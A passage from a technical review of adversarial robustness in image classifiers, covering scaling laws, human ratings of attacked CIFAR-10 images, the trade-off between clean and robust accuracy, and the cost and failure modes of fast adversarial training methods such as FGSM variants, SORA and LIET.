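where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the dataset grows. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and infinitely many images. Both B and E are larger when the images are worse. The curve also predicted the loss well for two generators that had played no part in the fitting, although it fitted the very worst generator poorly.

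The curve also indicates how to divide a fixed amount of computation between parameters and images. With high-quality images, both should grow at nearly the same rate. For a hundred times as much computation, the network should be about 9 times as large and the dataset about 11 times as large. With images from the worst generator, a simpler fit indicates that most of any additional computation should go to a larger network, because more bad images add little.

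By this standard, earlier record-setting networks were too large for the number of images they trained on. Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network with 79 million parameters, using the same amount of computation as the previous leading WideResNet, which had 267 million. The smaller network reached 71.6% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 70.7% for the larger one. The network that set the record of 73.71% used more computation. It trained on 500 million samples, drawn from 300 million different generated images and the real CIFAR-10 images, with seven generated samples for every real one. Another network, trained entirely on generated images, reached 71.7%.

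The outlook for further scaling is much worse. Even with unlimited images of perfect quality, the fitted curve levels off at a robust accuracy of about 90%. Reaching human performance, also estimated at about 90%, would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, several hundred million times as many as were used for the record-holding network. That would take 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024 an estimated 3,000 years.

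Of these two predictions, the claim that scaling current methods is impractical is the stronger, because it would hold even if the estimate were far too high. If the true requirement were a million times lower, it would still be 10²⁴ operations, hundreds of times the compute used for the current record, to train a classifier that sorts tiny images into ten classes.

The ceiling of 90% is less certain, because it depends on the shape of the curve. Bartoldson and colleagues tried three kinds of fit. Two include a constant like E, and for one of the better generators, the lowest possible loss is 0.56 and 0.55 in these fits. The simplest fit has no such constant, and for the same generator it predicts a loss of 0.50 at 10²⁵ operations, which is below both of those minimums. The data come from runs that used far less computation, so they can't show which shape is right. All three fits also assume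 the same training method and type of network, and a better method could have a different curve.

### Images that no longer match their labels

A ceiling below 100% would make sense if some attacked images were impossible to classify. Bartoldson and colleagues therefore tested the usual assumption that a change of at most 8/255 leaves the correct label the same. They checked it on the 2,629 test images that their best network misclassified under AutoAttack.

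Three people and GPT-4, an OpenAI model that can interpret images, assigned each attacked image to one of the ten classes. The people also rated their confidence as high or low, and later did the same for the clean versions. On average they got about 64% of the attacked images right, and each did at least 21% worse on these than on the clean versions. GPT-4 got 44% of the attacked images right.

The researchers called an image valid if at least two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one rater gave it with high confidence. This left 727 invalid images. In some, no object was recognisable. In 39% of the invalid images, most raters chose the same wrong class as the network. One attacked photograph of a horse no longer looked like a horse to the raters.

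Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier work in which attacks on robust networks fooled people more easily than attacks on ordinary networks did. An ordinary network often reacts to patterns that people don't notice, so an attack can change its answer without changing what a person sees. A robust network ignores many of those patterns, so an attack has to alter features that people also use.

Assuming the people would have correctly classified every image the network got right, their average accuracy on the full test set would be 90.5%, close to the ceiling from the fitted curve. This agreement is suggestive but may be a coincidence, because the human figure depends on one network's adversarial examples and a different network would produce different ones. The figure also doesn't measure how people would do under an attack aimed at them, since the perturbations were designed to fool the network.

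The study was also small, with only three human raters. All of them belonged to the research team, so they knew what the study was about. The team has since put some of the images online as a quiz to collect more answers. The raters also made mistakes on the clean versions, which suggests that some of the 727 images were hard to recognise before the attack. However, the rule for calling an image valid was generous, since one confident, correct answer was enough.

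Even at face value, invalid images explain only part of the gap, as they account for 28% of the network's errors. Removing them raises its robust accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5%, and the estimate for people from 90.5% to 96.5%. The network still fails on 1,902 images whose correct answer is visible. The invalid images matter more for future progress, because they make up about 7% of the test set and a network that judged images exactly as people do would be marked wrong on most of them. Bartoldson and colleagues propose excluding them from the benchmark and designing attacks that preserve the image's content. Their preliminary results suggest that adversarial training also produces invalid images, in which case it partly teaches networks the wrong answers.

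### Scale without adversarial training

Large vision models might become robust as a by-product of ordinary training on billions of images. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) compared 36 such models, trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images. The attacks shifted colours at random, overlaid geometric masks, added objects, applied blur and other corruptions, or replaced photographs with artistic renditions. They didn't use gradients or keep changes within a small limit. The researchers measured the share of correctly classified images that became misclassified.

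This share was about 3.2 points lower for every tenfold increase in training images, and 13.4 points lower for every tenfold increase in parameters. But models with more parameters had usually also trained on more images. When Zimmerli and colleagues separated the two factors, ten times as many images lowered the share by only 0.46 points, while ten times as many parameters lowered it by 12.53.

The quality of the images seems to matter more than their number. The best model, DINOv2-G, trained on 142 million carefully selected images and failed on 10.3% of the images it had originally classified correctly. Two SigLIP models did almost as well, but they trained on about 155 times as many images. The models also differ in architecture and training method, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of any one factor as cleanly as Bartoldson and colleagues' controlled runs. That may be why the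 two studies disagree about the value of more data. In the controlled runs, every additional image from a given generator was of the same quality, whereas the largest collections in the comparison of 36 models came from the web with less selection.

Zimmerli and colleagues leave open whether their trends hold for gradient-based attacks. Results from smaller ordinary models give little reason for optimism. Amini and colleagues tested an ordinary ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Its accuracy was 94.4% on clean images, but a gradient attack cut this to 49.1% at a limit of 1/255 and to 4.9% at 2/255. An adversarially trained network of the same design still had 77.7% accuracy at 2/255.

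## How much ordinary accuracy does robustness cost?

The most robust CIFAR-10 networks misclassify about 6% of unaltered test images. An ordinary WideResNet-28-10 misclassifies about 4%, and the best ordinary model about 0.5%.

This section covers the difference in clean accuracy between a robust model and an ordinary one, not the further accuracy the robust model loses under attack.

### Compared with what?

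Papers on robust training usually report the clean accuracy of the new model but not that of an ordinary model. Bunzel's VanillaBench adds this comparison for 186 robust models from the RobustBench leaderboard. The table gives their average loss of clean accuracy, in percentage points, relative to the best and median ordinary models on public leaderboards for each dataset.

| Data and limit | Robust models | Loss against best | Against median | Against same or similar architecture | Against same architecture only |
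|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity, 8/255 | 98 | 12.01 | 11.41 | 7.59 | 7.92 |
| CIFAR-10, L2, 0.5 | 20 | 7.71 | 7.11 | 3.50 | 4.04 |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity, 8/255 | 38 | 29.47 | 24.34 | 17.47 | 13.96 |
| ImageNet, L-infinity, 4/255 | 30 | 17.88 | 9.48 | 8.52 | 8.52 |

On ImageNet, the accuracy loss measured against the best ordinary model is about twice the loss measured against the median one. The best model is a sensible baseline for a developer who can choose any model. But it may have a newer design or far more training data, so comparing against it shows little about the effect of adversarial training itself. To measure that effect, the two models should at least share an architecture.

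Bunzel could match the architecture exactly for only 90 models. Another 94 have approximate matches, because Bunzel found no published accuracy for an ordinary version, and two have no match. All the ImageNet matches are exact, but 28 of the 38 CIFAR-100 matches are approximate, and some of these look wrong. The most robust CIFAR-100 network, a WideResNet-70-16, has 75.13% clean accuracy and a listed loss of 20.21 points, which implies a baseline of 95.34%. That is the accuracy Bunzel gives for the substitute architecture on CIFAR-10, a much easier task. An ordinary WideResNet-28-10 reaches 80.75% on CIFAR-100, and the loss would be 5.6 points against that baseline. The CIFAR-100 average of 17.47 points is therefore probably too high. The average for exact matches avoids this error but covers just ten models.

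Two other features of the comparison probably make the accuracy loss look smaller than it is. About a quarter of the robust networks on the two L-infinity CIFAR lists were trained on extra data that their baselines generally lacked. The ImageNet baselines were trained with the original recipes, although better recipes now exist for the same architectures.

### A problem where the loss is unavoidable

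Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a two-class problem in which no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust, however much data it learns from. The label y is +1 or −1, and each input has one reliable feature and many weak ones. The reliable feature equals y 95% of the time and −y otherwise. Each weak feature is a random number with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

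Suppose there are 10,000 weak features and η is 0.03. The sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 51% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time. An ordinary classifier will therefore rely on the weak features.

An attacker who can change every value by 0.06, or 2η, can move the mean of each weak feature from 0.03 to −0.03, or the other way round. The average then points to the wrong class 99.9% of the time. The reliable feature is +1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 barely affects it. A classifier that uses only this feature has 95% accuracy with or without the attack.

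Counting errors shows why no classifier can achieve both the highest accuracy and the highest robustness. Out of 10,000 inputs, the reliable feature is wrong on about 500. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy makes 100 errors. Suppose they all fall among those 500. To get the other 400 right, the classifier has to follow the weak features instead of the reliable one on 80% of the inputs where the reliable one is wrong.

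Now the attacker reverses the weak features on every input. The 9,500 inputs with a correct reliable feature look exactly like the earlier conflicts, so the classifier again follows the weak features 80% of the time. Those features are now wrong, so it classifies only 1,900 of these inputs correctly. On the remaining 500, all the evidence points to the wrong class, and it gets none right. Its robust accuracy is 19%, or lower if some of the 100 clean errors fall outside the earlier conflicts.

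In general, if the reliable feature is correct with probability p and the classifier's clean error rate is δ, then

robust accuracy ≤ δ · p / (1 − p).

For p = 0.95, the limit on robust accuracy is 19δ. At 96% clean accuracy, robust accuracy can be at most 76%. At 95%, the limit is 95%, which the reliable feature achieves by itself. Raising clean accuracy from 95% to 99% therefore reduces the best achievable robust accuracy by at least 76 points, from 95% to at most 19%. A few more training examples restored robustness in the earlier example with noisy weights, but they would not help here because the weak features actually predict the label.

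Experiments on real images show a similar pattern. When Tsipras and colleagues used small training sets, adversarial training raised clean accuracy, especially on MNIST, probably because the altered images served as extra data. With larger training sets, the ordinary networks had higher clean accuracy than the robust ones. The group also trained linear classifiers on MNIST. The ordinary one gave weight even to features that barely correlate with the label, while the robust one ignored them. A classifier restricted to the better-correlated features was robust without adversarial training. Adding weaker features raised its clean accuracy but lowered its robustness.

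*Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, a 2026 paper, cites a related and still influential explanation from Ilyas and colleagues, which attributes the loss of accuracy to features that are useful for classifying clean images but sensitive to small perturbations.

### Do photographs behave like this?

One objection is that the attack in the constructed problem may change the correct answer. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) argues that, under a stricter definition, the attack does not produce proper adversarial examples. A calculation for the example above supports this. After the attack, the reliable feature, when it is correct, favours the original label by 19 to 1, but the weak features typically favour the other label by about 66 million to 1. Someone who knew exactly how the data arise, but not that an attack had taken place,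 would therefore choose the other label.

The example therefore applies to photographs only if they contain patterns that predict the label well, that people ignore, and that a permitted change can reverse. Tsipras and colleagues think such patterns could help explain why models outperform people on some benchmarks.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argue that the loss of accuracy is not inevitable, because image classes are far enough apart. They measured the L-infinity distance from each image to the nearest training image of a different class. On CIFAR-10, the smallest distance was 0.212 between two training images and 0.220 between a test image and a training image, compared with the usual attack limit of 0.031. Results were similar on MNIST, SVHN (photographed house numbers) and a subset of ImageNet, apart from a handful of very noisy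 images and duplicates with conflicting labels.

They then proved that if any two possible images of different classes are at least 2r apart, some classifier is perfectly accurate and also robust to every change up to size r. This classifier chooses the class of the nearest possible image. Suppose every cat picture is at least 0.212 from every dog picture. A cat picture changed by 0.031 is still within 0.031 of a cat picture and at least 0.181 from any dog picture, so the classifier still chooses "cat". Its scores also change gradually between classes.

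This classifier requires every possible image of each class. A classifier that looks for the nearest training image can get a new cat photograph wrong, because the photograph may lie closer to a training photograph of a dog than to any of a cat. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured finite collections of images, while their theorem concerns all possible images. They expect close pairs to be rare, since none appeared in the test sets.

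In the constructed problem, two inputs typically differ by more than 5 in at least one of the 10,000 weak features. Even among tens of thousands of inputs, the closest pair from different classes would be about 4 apart, roughly 70 times the attack limit. By this measure, the classes are better separated than those of CIFAR-10, yet no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust. Large distances between sampled images are therefore weak evidence that an accurate, robust classifier exists.

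Their training experiments give better evidence that current methods cause at least part of the accuracy loss. On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network classified 99.8% of clean training images correctly but only 83.5% of clean test images, a gap of 16 points, compared with six for an ordinary network. The robust network had learned the training images but generalised poorly, even to unaltered images.

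Yang and colleagues then added dropout, a standard technique that switches off random parts of a network during training. On SVHN, it raised a TRADES network's clean accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% and its accuracy under ten-step PGD from 54.4% to 62.4%. On CIFAR-10, one TRADES network gained 0.2 points of clean accuracy and 3.7 points under attack, while a network trained with plain adversarial training gained 1.7 points of clean accuracy but lost 0.4 under attack. If a change in training improves both kinds of accuracy, the network had not yet reached the point where one could rise only if the other fell.

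### Does the loss come from the definition?

Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, attribute the loss of ordinary accuracy to the usual training objective. This objective trains a model to give the same class probabilities throughout the perturbation set, but the correct probabilities may change even when the most likely class stays the same.

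Suppose a picture is 90% likely to show a cat, and a slightly blurrier version within the perturbation set is 60% likely to. A perfect model would report 90% and 60%. The usual objective compares the second prediction with the first picture's true probability and gives a divergence of 0.23, so training pushes the model away from the correct answer. In symbols, the usual robust error on an image x is

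max over x′ of KL( true(x) ‖ model(x′) ),

where x′ is any image in the perturbation set around x. Pang and colleagues' alternative, SCORE, is

max over x′ of KL( true(x′) ‖ model(x′) ).

SCORE compares each prediction with the true probability for the same image, so a perfect model has an error of zero. Nobody knows the true probabilities for real photographs, so training can't minimise SCORE directly. Pang and colleagues proved that if a distance metric replaces the KL divergence, the usual error and SCORE differ by at most a constant, which measures how much the true probabilities vary within the perturbation set. Lowering the usual error helps until it reaches that constant. Lowering it further makes the model too smooth and can raise SCORE again, which they suggest is one cause of robust overfitting.

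Replacing the KL divergence in TRADES with squared error and capping the loss raised a ResNet-18's clean accuracy from 81.5% to 83.8% and its accuracy under AutoAttack from 49.1% to 49.6%. With squared error, a WideResNet-28-10 trained with a million generated images reached 88.6% on clean images and 61.0% under attack, compared with 86.0% and 60.7% for an earlier method. Most of the gain in clean accuracy came from lowering β, the weight on stable predictions, from 6 to 3. With β at 6, clean accuracy was only 86.6%.

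The new definition changes the training loss but not the test. Pang and colleagues still count errors as ordinary robustness tests do, assuming that the correct label stays the same throughout the perturbation set. In the constructed problem, the most likely label changes within that set, so their argument doesn't remove the loss of accuracy there. They also expect some loss of accuracy to remain in practice because training data are limited.

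### Attempts to reduce the loss

The simplest way to recover clean accuracy is to give clean images more weight in training, but the results are mixed. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) reports an experiment in which networks trained on perturbations of several sizes, including zero. Doubling the relative weight of the clean images raised a WideResNet-28-10's clean accuracy from 94.2% to 94.6% but lowered its robust accuracy at 8/255 from 48.3% to 46.6%. On a ResNet-18, clean accuracy rose by 0.7 points and robust accuracy by 1.4.

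Another approach keeps an ordinary classifier and a robust one and mixes their probabilities:

mixed probability = (1 − α) · ordinary + α · robust.

This can work because robust classifiers tend to be more confident when they are right than when they are wrong. *MixedNUTS* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) uses this tendency and counts the ordinary classifier's chosen class as 100% likely. For example, the robust classifier might give a clean photograph of a cat a 45% probability of being a dog and 40% of being a cat, while the ordinary classifier correctly chooses cat. If the robust classifier has a weight of α = 0.6, the mixture gives cat 0.64 and dog 0.27, which corrects the mistake.

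Under attack, the ordinary classifier is now the one that errs, choosing dog. If the robust classifier gives cat 90% and dog 5%, the mixture still prefers cat, by 0.54 to 0.43. If the robust classifier gives cat only 60% and dog 30%, the mixture chooses dog, an error that the robust classifier alone would have avoided. In this example, the mixture chooses cat only when the robust classifier's lead for cat over dog exceeds two thirds, and with α below one half no lead would be large enough.

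MixedNUTS therefore transforms the robust classifier's scores to widen the difference in confidence between its right and wrong answers. An algorithm chooses the transformation's three parameters to maximise clean accuracy while keeping robust accuracy above a set level. Neither network needs retraining. On CIFAR-100, Bai and colleagues report clean accuracy 7.86 points higher than that of the best single robust model, with robust accuracy only 0.87 points lower. On CIFAR-10, the mixture reaches 95.2% clean accuracy and 69.7% robust accuracy.

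The mixture requires running two networks on every input. Its robust accuracy also needs careful testing, because treating the ordinary classifier's choice as certain makes that classifier's gradient zero, a known cause of gradient masking. Bai and colleagues designed adaptive attacks to get around this. If their figures are correct, the single networks were well short of the best possible combination of clean and robust accuracy. But a mixture is still a classifier, so the same limit would apply to it in the constructed problem.

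Other researchers have tried to change how training treats hard examples. Wang and Liu (2025), in *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry*, argue that adversarial training over-learns these examples, contrary to the common view that networks learn them poorly and training should focus on them. They measured how far an attack moves a network's class scores on CIFAR-10. After adversarial training, the scores moved less on images where the attack succeeded than on images where it failed. After ordinary training, with random noise as the perturbation, the pattern was reversed. Wang and Liu conclude that adversarial training forces the scores of hard images to stay nearly constant when it should move the decision boundary further from them.

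The measurement has a simpler explanation. If the correct class leads by 8 and an attack reduces the lead by 5, the answer stays correct despite the large change. If it leads by 1 and the attack reduces the lead by 2, a smaller change causes an error. Images near the boundary would then show small score changes whether or not the network had over-learned them. The researchers also sorted images only by whether the final answer was correct. At the accuracies they report for such a network, about a third of the failures would be images it misclassifies even without an attack.

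Their method, RPAT, adds a penalty that makes the scores change evenly on the way from a clean image to its adversarial version. Halfway between the two images, the scores should also be halfway. This resembles the earlier penalties on departures from local linearity. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, the results were:

| Training | Clean | AutoAttack | Clean with RPAT | AutoAttack with RPAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
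| Adversarial training | 82.92% | 46.74% | 83.20% | 48.00% |
| TRADES | 79.67% | 47.62% | 80.02% | 47.47% |
| MART | 77.93% | 46.70% | 75.44% | 47.03% |

An ordinary ResNet-18 reaches 93.02% clean accuracy in Bunzel's comparison. Measured against that figure, plain adversarial training loses about ten points, and RPAT recovers about 0.3 of them. RPAT's gains in clean accuracy are larger on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, mostly between one and three points.

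A follow-up experiment by Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, gives more direct evidence because it changes the training. They weakened the perturbations only on images whose classification an attack of less than 0.8/255 could already change. Robustness hardly changed, and clean accuracy rose with a perturbation of 0.8/255. When they instead weakened the perturbations on all the other images, the network became much less robust. Training with full-strength attacks on images very close to the decision boundary therefore seems to lower clean accuracy and bring little benefit.

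Among earlier methods, GAIRAT and MAIL give more weight to images near the decision boundary, while MMA adapts the size of the perturbation to each image. In Wang and Liu's comparison on a small network, all three scored between 37% and 40% under AutoAttack, about ten points below plain adversarial training with averaged model weights. However, MMA had the highest clean accuracy, at 85.5%.

### Is the loss inevitable?

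Researchers agree that current methods usually reduce clean accuracy when training data are plentiful, but they disagree about whether better methods could avoid this on photographs. The proofs don't settle the question, because each proof's assumptions about the data determine its answer. Tsipras and colleagues assume that a permitted change can reverse most of the evidence for a label, whereas Yang and colleagues assume that it can't bring an image anywhere near another class.

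Human ratings of attacked CIFAR-10 images suggest that neither assumption fits perfectly. With changes of up to 8/255, people no longer recognised about 7% of the test images as their original class, so some permitted changes alter what people see. This limits robust accuracy but need not lower clean accuracy much, since few natural photographs are likely to resemble those altered images.

The leaderboard provides some evidence that most of the accuracy loss on CIFAR-10 is avoidable. In Bunzel's figures, the ten most robust networks have an average clean accuracy of 93.7%, compared with 87.5% for all 98. If robustness always reduced accuracy, the most robust networks should be among the least accurate. Many of them are larger or have more training images, which seems to improve both robustness and accuracy. Robust networks are further behind on harder datasets. The ten most robust average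 74.9% on CIFAR-100 and 77.9% on ImageNet, 21 and 13 points below the best ordinary models.

No one knows how much of the remaining accuracy loss on CIFAR-10 is unavoidable. The record-holding network is only about two percentage points less accurate than an ordinary WideResNet-28-10, but it is much larger and was trained on hundreds of millions of generated images. An ordinary network of the same size, trained on the same images, might do considerably better than 96%. Bunzel found no published accuracy for an ordinary version of the record-holding architecture, which would be the fairest comparison.

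## What does it cost in computation, and why can the training go wrong?

Most of the computation in adversarial training goes into searching for perturbations. Some searches take less computation, but a network trained with them can suddenly lose all its robustness. Training with the full PGD search is more stable, but if it goes on too long, the network becomes less robust on new images.

### Counting the passes

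Ordinary training takes one forward pass per batch, which computes the scores and the loss, and one backward pass, which computes the gradients. Each step of a PGD attack also takes one forward and one backward pass, so a K-step attack followed by a weight update takes K + 1 of each. Training with a ten-step attack therefore takes 11 times as many passes per batch as ordinary training.

The ninefold estimate by Bartoldson and colleagues is lower because backward passes differ in cost. In ordinary training, a backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as a forward pass, so the whole iteration costs about three forward passes. An attack step needs the gradient for the image but not for the weights, which makes its backward pass about as cheap as a forward pass. Their training uses the TRADES loss, and one iteration costs, in forward passes:

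- 20 for the ten attack steps;
- 1 for the predictions on the clean images, which the attack needs for comparison;
- 2 for computing the loss on the clean and the attacked images;
- 4 for the backward pass through both sets of images.

The total is 27, nine times the 3 for ordinary training. Plain adversarial training doesn't need the clean images, so by the same count it takes (2K + 3)/3 times as much computation as ordinary training, where K is the number of steps. That is 7.7 times as much for ten steps, 5.7 for seven, and 1.7 for one.

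### Free and fast training

In 2019, Ali Shafahi and colleagues proposed "free" adversarial training, which builds the attack from computation that training already does. A single backward pass can compute the gradients for both the weights and the image. Free training uses both at once, changing the weights to lower the loss and the perturbation to raise it. It repeats this several times on the same batch, then uses the final perturbation as the starting point for the next batch.

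If each batch is repeated eight times, the developer might cut passes through the data from 200 to 25. Training then needs the same number of forward and backward passes as ordinary training, whereas seven-step PGD would need eight times as many. Shafahi and colleagues reported that their method could be 7 to 30 times faster than other strong forms of adversarial training.

Free training produces somewhat worse perturbations, because each one uses a gradient computed before the latest weight update and starts from a perturbation built for different images. In tests reported in *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026), free training reached 42.2% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, compared with 46.2% for ten-step PGD training.

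In 2020, Eric Wong, Leslie Rice and Zico Kolter introduced "fast" adversarial training, which returns to the single-step attack. In experiments by Mądry and colleagues, networks trained on that attack had no robustness to PGD. Wong and colleagues found that single-step training could work if the step began at a random point in the perturbation set instead of at the clean image. The method then clips the result back into the set and updates the weights, so each batch takes two forward and two backward passes.

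"Fast is better than free" reported 45% accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10 after six minutes of training, compared with ten hours for free training to reach the same level. The paper's single-step attack can't explain this hundredfold saving, since free training already makes no more passes through the network than ordinary training. Most of the saving must have come from the standard techniques the paper also used to speed up training, such as lower-precision arithmetic and a shorter schedule.

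### How robustness collapses

Wong and colleagues also described a failure of single-step training called catastrophic overfitting, in which accuracy under multi-step attacks drops to nearly zero, often within one pass through the data. Accuracy under the single-step attack rises at the same time, so a developer who tests only with that attack sees an improvement.

Teymourian and colleagues trained such a network, a variant of ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10 with single steps of 8/255 and no random start, then attacked it with single steps of other sizes. It classified 91.3% of test images correctly after a step of 5/255, but only 38.2% after a smaller step of 3/255. Under PGD, its accuracy was below 0.2% at both sizes.

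A larger step can raise the loss less than a smaller one only if the loss rises and then falls again along the way. Early in training, the loss is close to linear around each image, so a single step finds nearly the worst point. But every step has the same length, so the network can lower its training loss by fitting only the points where the steps land, without fitting those between the image and the end of the step.

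As a made-up example, suppose that the loss along the direction of the attack is

0.2 + 4t − 4.1t²,

where t = 1 is the full training step. At the clean image the loss is 0.2, and the correct class has a probability of 82%. At the end of the step the loss is only 0.1, and the probability is 90%. Just before the halfway point, however, the loss reaches 1.18 and the probability falls to 31%. The single step jumps over this peak, while PGD, which moves in smaller steps and recomputes the gradient, can stop near it.

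The "adversarial" example at t = 1 is now easier for the network than the clean image. Lin (2025), in *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, calls such inputs abnormal adversarial examples and links them closely to the start of the collapse. Lin describes a feedback loop in which training on abnormal examples bends the decision boundary further, which makes the next single-step attacks produce more of them. Lin reports that suppressing these examples during training can prevent the collapse.

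The loss surface starts to bend slightly before the failure shows up in accuracy. Teymourian and colleagues compared the direction of the input gradient before and after the attack step; the two directions agree when the surface is nearly linear. In one CIFAR-10 run, the agreement began to drop around batch 3,775, and accuracy under the single-step attack visibly diverged from accuracy under the multi-step attack about 50 batches later.

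They describe clean accuracy as unaffected by the collapse, which fits the 83.8% clean accuracy of their CIFAR-10 network but not their results on harder data. On PathMNIST, a set of small medical images of tissue, the network had 36.5% clean accuracy after single-step training, compared with 88.2% after ordinary training.

### Attempts to prevent the collapse

A random start varies where the steps land, but often not enough. In tests by Teymourian and colleagues on CIFAR-10, it worked with the ResNet-18 variant, which reached 42.5% accuracy under AutoAttack, but robust accuracy was zero with a wider network. The later method N-FGSM draws the random start from a wider range and skips the clipping afterwards. It reached 45.3% on the wider network.

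Other methods shape the loss surface directly. GradAlign penalises differences between the input gradients at neighbouring points, and ELLE penalises departures from local linearity. Another group of methods starts each attack from an earlier perturbation, which makes a single step more effective. Zhao and colleagues describe versions that start from the previous batch's perturbation, from the same image's perturbation in the previous pass through the data, or from a running average of past gradient signs.

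In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) reimplemented more than twenty methods with the same networks, training schedule and data. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack and training time for some of these methods, averaged over three runs. FGSM-PGI starts from earlier perturbations, and LIET is meant to prevent the collapse by removing information about the label.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | Minutes | TinyImageNet | Minutes |
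|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single step, random start | 43.09% | 32 | 16.33% | 135 |
| N-FGSM | 47.77% | 32 | 18.79% | 136 |
| GradAlign | 47.99% | 94 | 17.87% | 599 |
| FGSM-PGI | 49.89% | 44 | 19.55% | 187 |
| LIET | 49.99% | 43 | 19.88% | 191 |
| PGD with averaged weights | 50.49% | 117 | 19.77% | 476 |

On both datasets, LIET comes within about half a point of PGD and takes at most 40% of the time. Yao and Pan helped develop LIET, so an independent comparison would be welcome, but FGSM-PGI comes from a different group and does almost as well. FGSM-PGI's main drawback is memory use. On TinyImageNet it needed 18.6 GB, compared with 4.6 GB for LIET, probably because it stores past perturbations for every training image.

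GradAlign took longer than PGD on TinyImageNet, although Teymourian and colleagues count only three forward and two backward passes for it. Pass counts can understate how long such methods take, because training has to differentiate the input gradients, which adds computation to the backward pass.

An average over several runs can also hide a run in which robustness collapsed. On CIFAR-10, ELLE's accuracy under AutoAttack averaged 32.5% over three runs, with a standard deviation of 25.3 points, which suggests that one run lost nearly all its robustness. Its average under 50-step PGD, a weaker attack, was 47.2%, so testing with PGD alone would have hidden most of the problem.

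The simplest protection is to save the network regularly and keep the best version. Pan and Yao kept the version with the highest accuracy under ten-step PGD on held-out images. With this rule, even single-step training without a random start scored 37.3% on CIFAR-10, whereas the same kind of training ended at zero in experiments by Teymourian and colleagues. A developer can also switch to PGD when robustness starts to fall, as Li and colleagues proposed in 2020. Their method has to run PGD regularly to detect the fall. Teymourian and colleagues suggest monitoring the gradient directions instead, which takes almost no computation.

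### Choosing the length of the step

SORA, the method of Teymourian and colleagues, adjusts the length of the single step to the shape of the loss surface. In the made-up example, the slope along the attack is 4 at the clean image and −4.2 at the end of the step. If the slope changes at a steady rate, it reaches zero after 4/8.2, or 0.49, of the step, which is where the loss peaks. In general, the best length is

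α / (1 − r),

where α is the length of the step just taken and r is the slope after the step divided by the slope before it. Here r is −1.05. If r is 1 or more, the loss isn't levelling off, and SORA takes the longest step it allows.

SORA gets the slope before the step from the attack and the slope after it from the backward pass for the weight update, extended by one layer to reach the image. It therefore still makes only two forward and two backward passes. The second slope is available too late to correct the current batch, so SORA uses a running average of r to set the step for the next one.

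In practice, SORA replaces α in the formula with a constant, 0.02, and caps the result at 16/255 when the limit is 8/255. It then draws a separate random step length between zero and that result for each colour value. The result was almost always at the cap on CIFAR-10, which gives an average step of 8/255, but it kept changing on PathMNIST.

Teymourian and colleagues report these results for the ResNet-18 variant, with robust accuracy under AutoAttack:

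| Training | Passes per batch, forward + backward | CIFAR-10, robust | PathMNIST, clean | PathMNIST, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single step, random start | 2 + 2 | 42.48% | 60.34% | 1.03% |
| N-FGSM | 2 + 2 | 43.95% | 74.86% | 1.90% |
| ELLE | 3 + 2 | 40.63% | 79.80% | 34.60% |
| SORA | 2 + 2 | 43.83% | 84.88% | 35.54% |
| PGD, two steps | 3 + 3 | 42.30% | 83.49% | 40.84% |
| PGD, ten steps | 11 + 11 | 46.15% | 77.62% | 50.70% |

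N-FGSM and SORA are equally robust on CIFAR-10, but only N-FGSM collapses on PathMNIST. SORA's adaptive step length seems to explain the difference. In a separate test on PathMNIST, SORA scored 45.6% under ten-step PGD with the adaptive length and 17.2% without it. Using the same length for every colour value made almost no difference.

The gap of nearly 34 points between SORA and N-FGSM overstates SORA's lead over other methods that need little computation. ELLE is only a point behind SORA, though it takes about twice as long and three times the memory. N-FGSM can also improve with different settings. Halving its step raised its accuracy under ten-step PGD from 18.8% to 37.1% on PathMNIST, but lowered it from 48.7% to 39.8% on CIFAR-10. The retuned network's accuracy could be much lower under AutoAttack than under PGD, since the original settings gave only 1.9% under AutoAttack.

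Teymourian and colleagues argue that a method that needs new settings for every dataset is no longer fast. Pan and Yao's timings support this, since three LIET runs on CIFAR-10 take 130 minutes, longer than one run of PGD. SORA used the same settings everywhere and didn't collapse in any of the reported experiments, but it wasn't always the best of the fast methods. With a wide network on TinyImageNet, it scored 14.3% under AutoAttack, compared with 16.6% for N-FGSM.

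A second attack step may be a better use of computation on difficult data. Two-step PGD makes one and a half times as many passes as SORA and is five points more robust on PathMNIST. Ten-step PGD is another ten points more robust, but its clean accuracy is lower. Teymourian and colleagues themselves say that multi-step training may be more suitable when computation is not a major concern.

### When longer training makes a network less robust

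Robust overfitting, the gradual loss of robust accuracy on test images, is slower than catastrophic overfitting and affects PGD training too.

In 2020, Rice, Wong and Kolter ran adversarial training on SVHN, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, with both L-infinity and L2 limits, and tracked robust accuracy on test images throughout. They continued until the training loss hardly fell any more, as developers often do in ordinary training because it rarely does much harm to test accuracy. Robust accuracy typically peaked soon after the first cut in the learning rate, which sets the size of the weight updates, and then declined. In the adversarial weight perturbation experiments, the robust accuracy of a ResNet-18 fell about eight percentage points from its peak.

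A loss of that size is larger than the gain from most new training objectives, so early stopping alone could rival them. Rice and colleagues also tried standard remedies for overfitting, including penalties on the weights and altered copies of the training images. None, used alone, did much better than early stopping.

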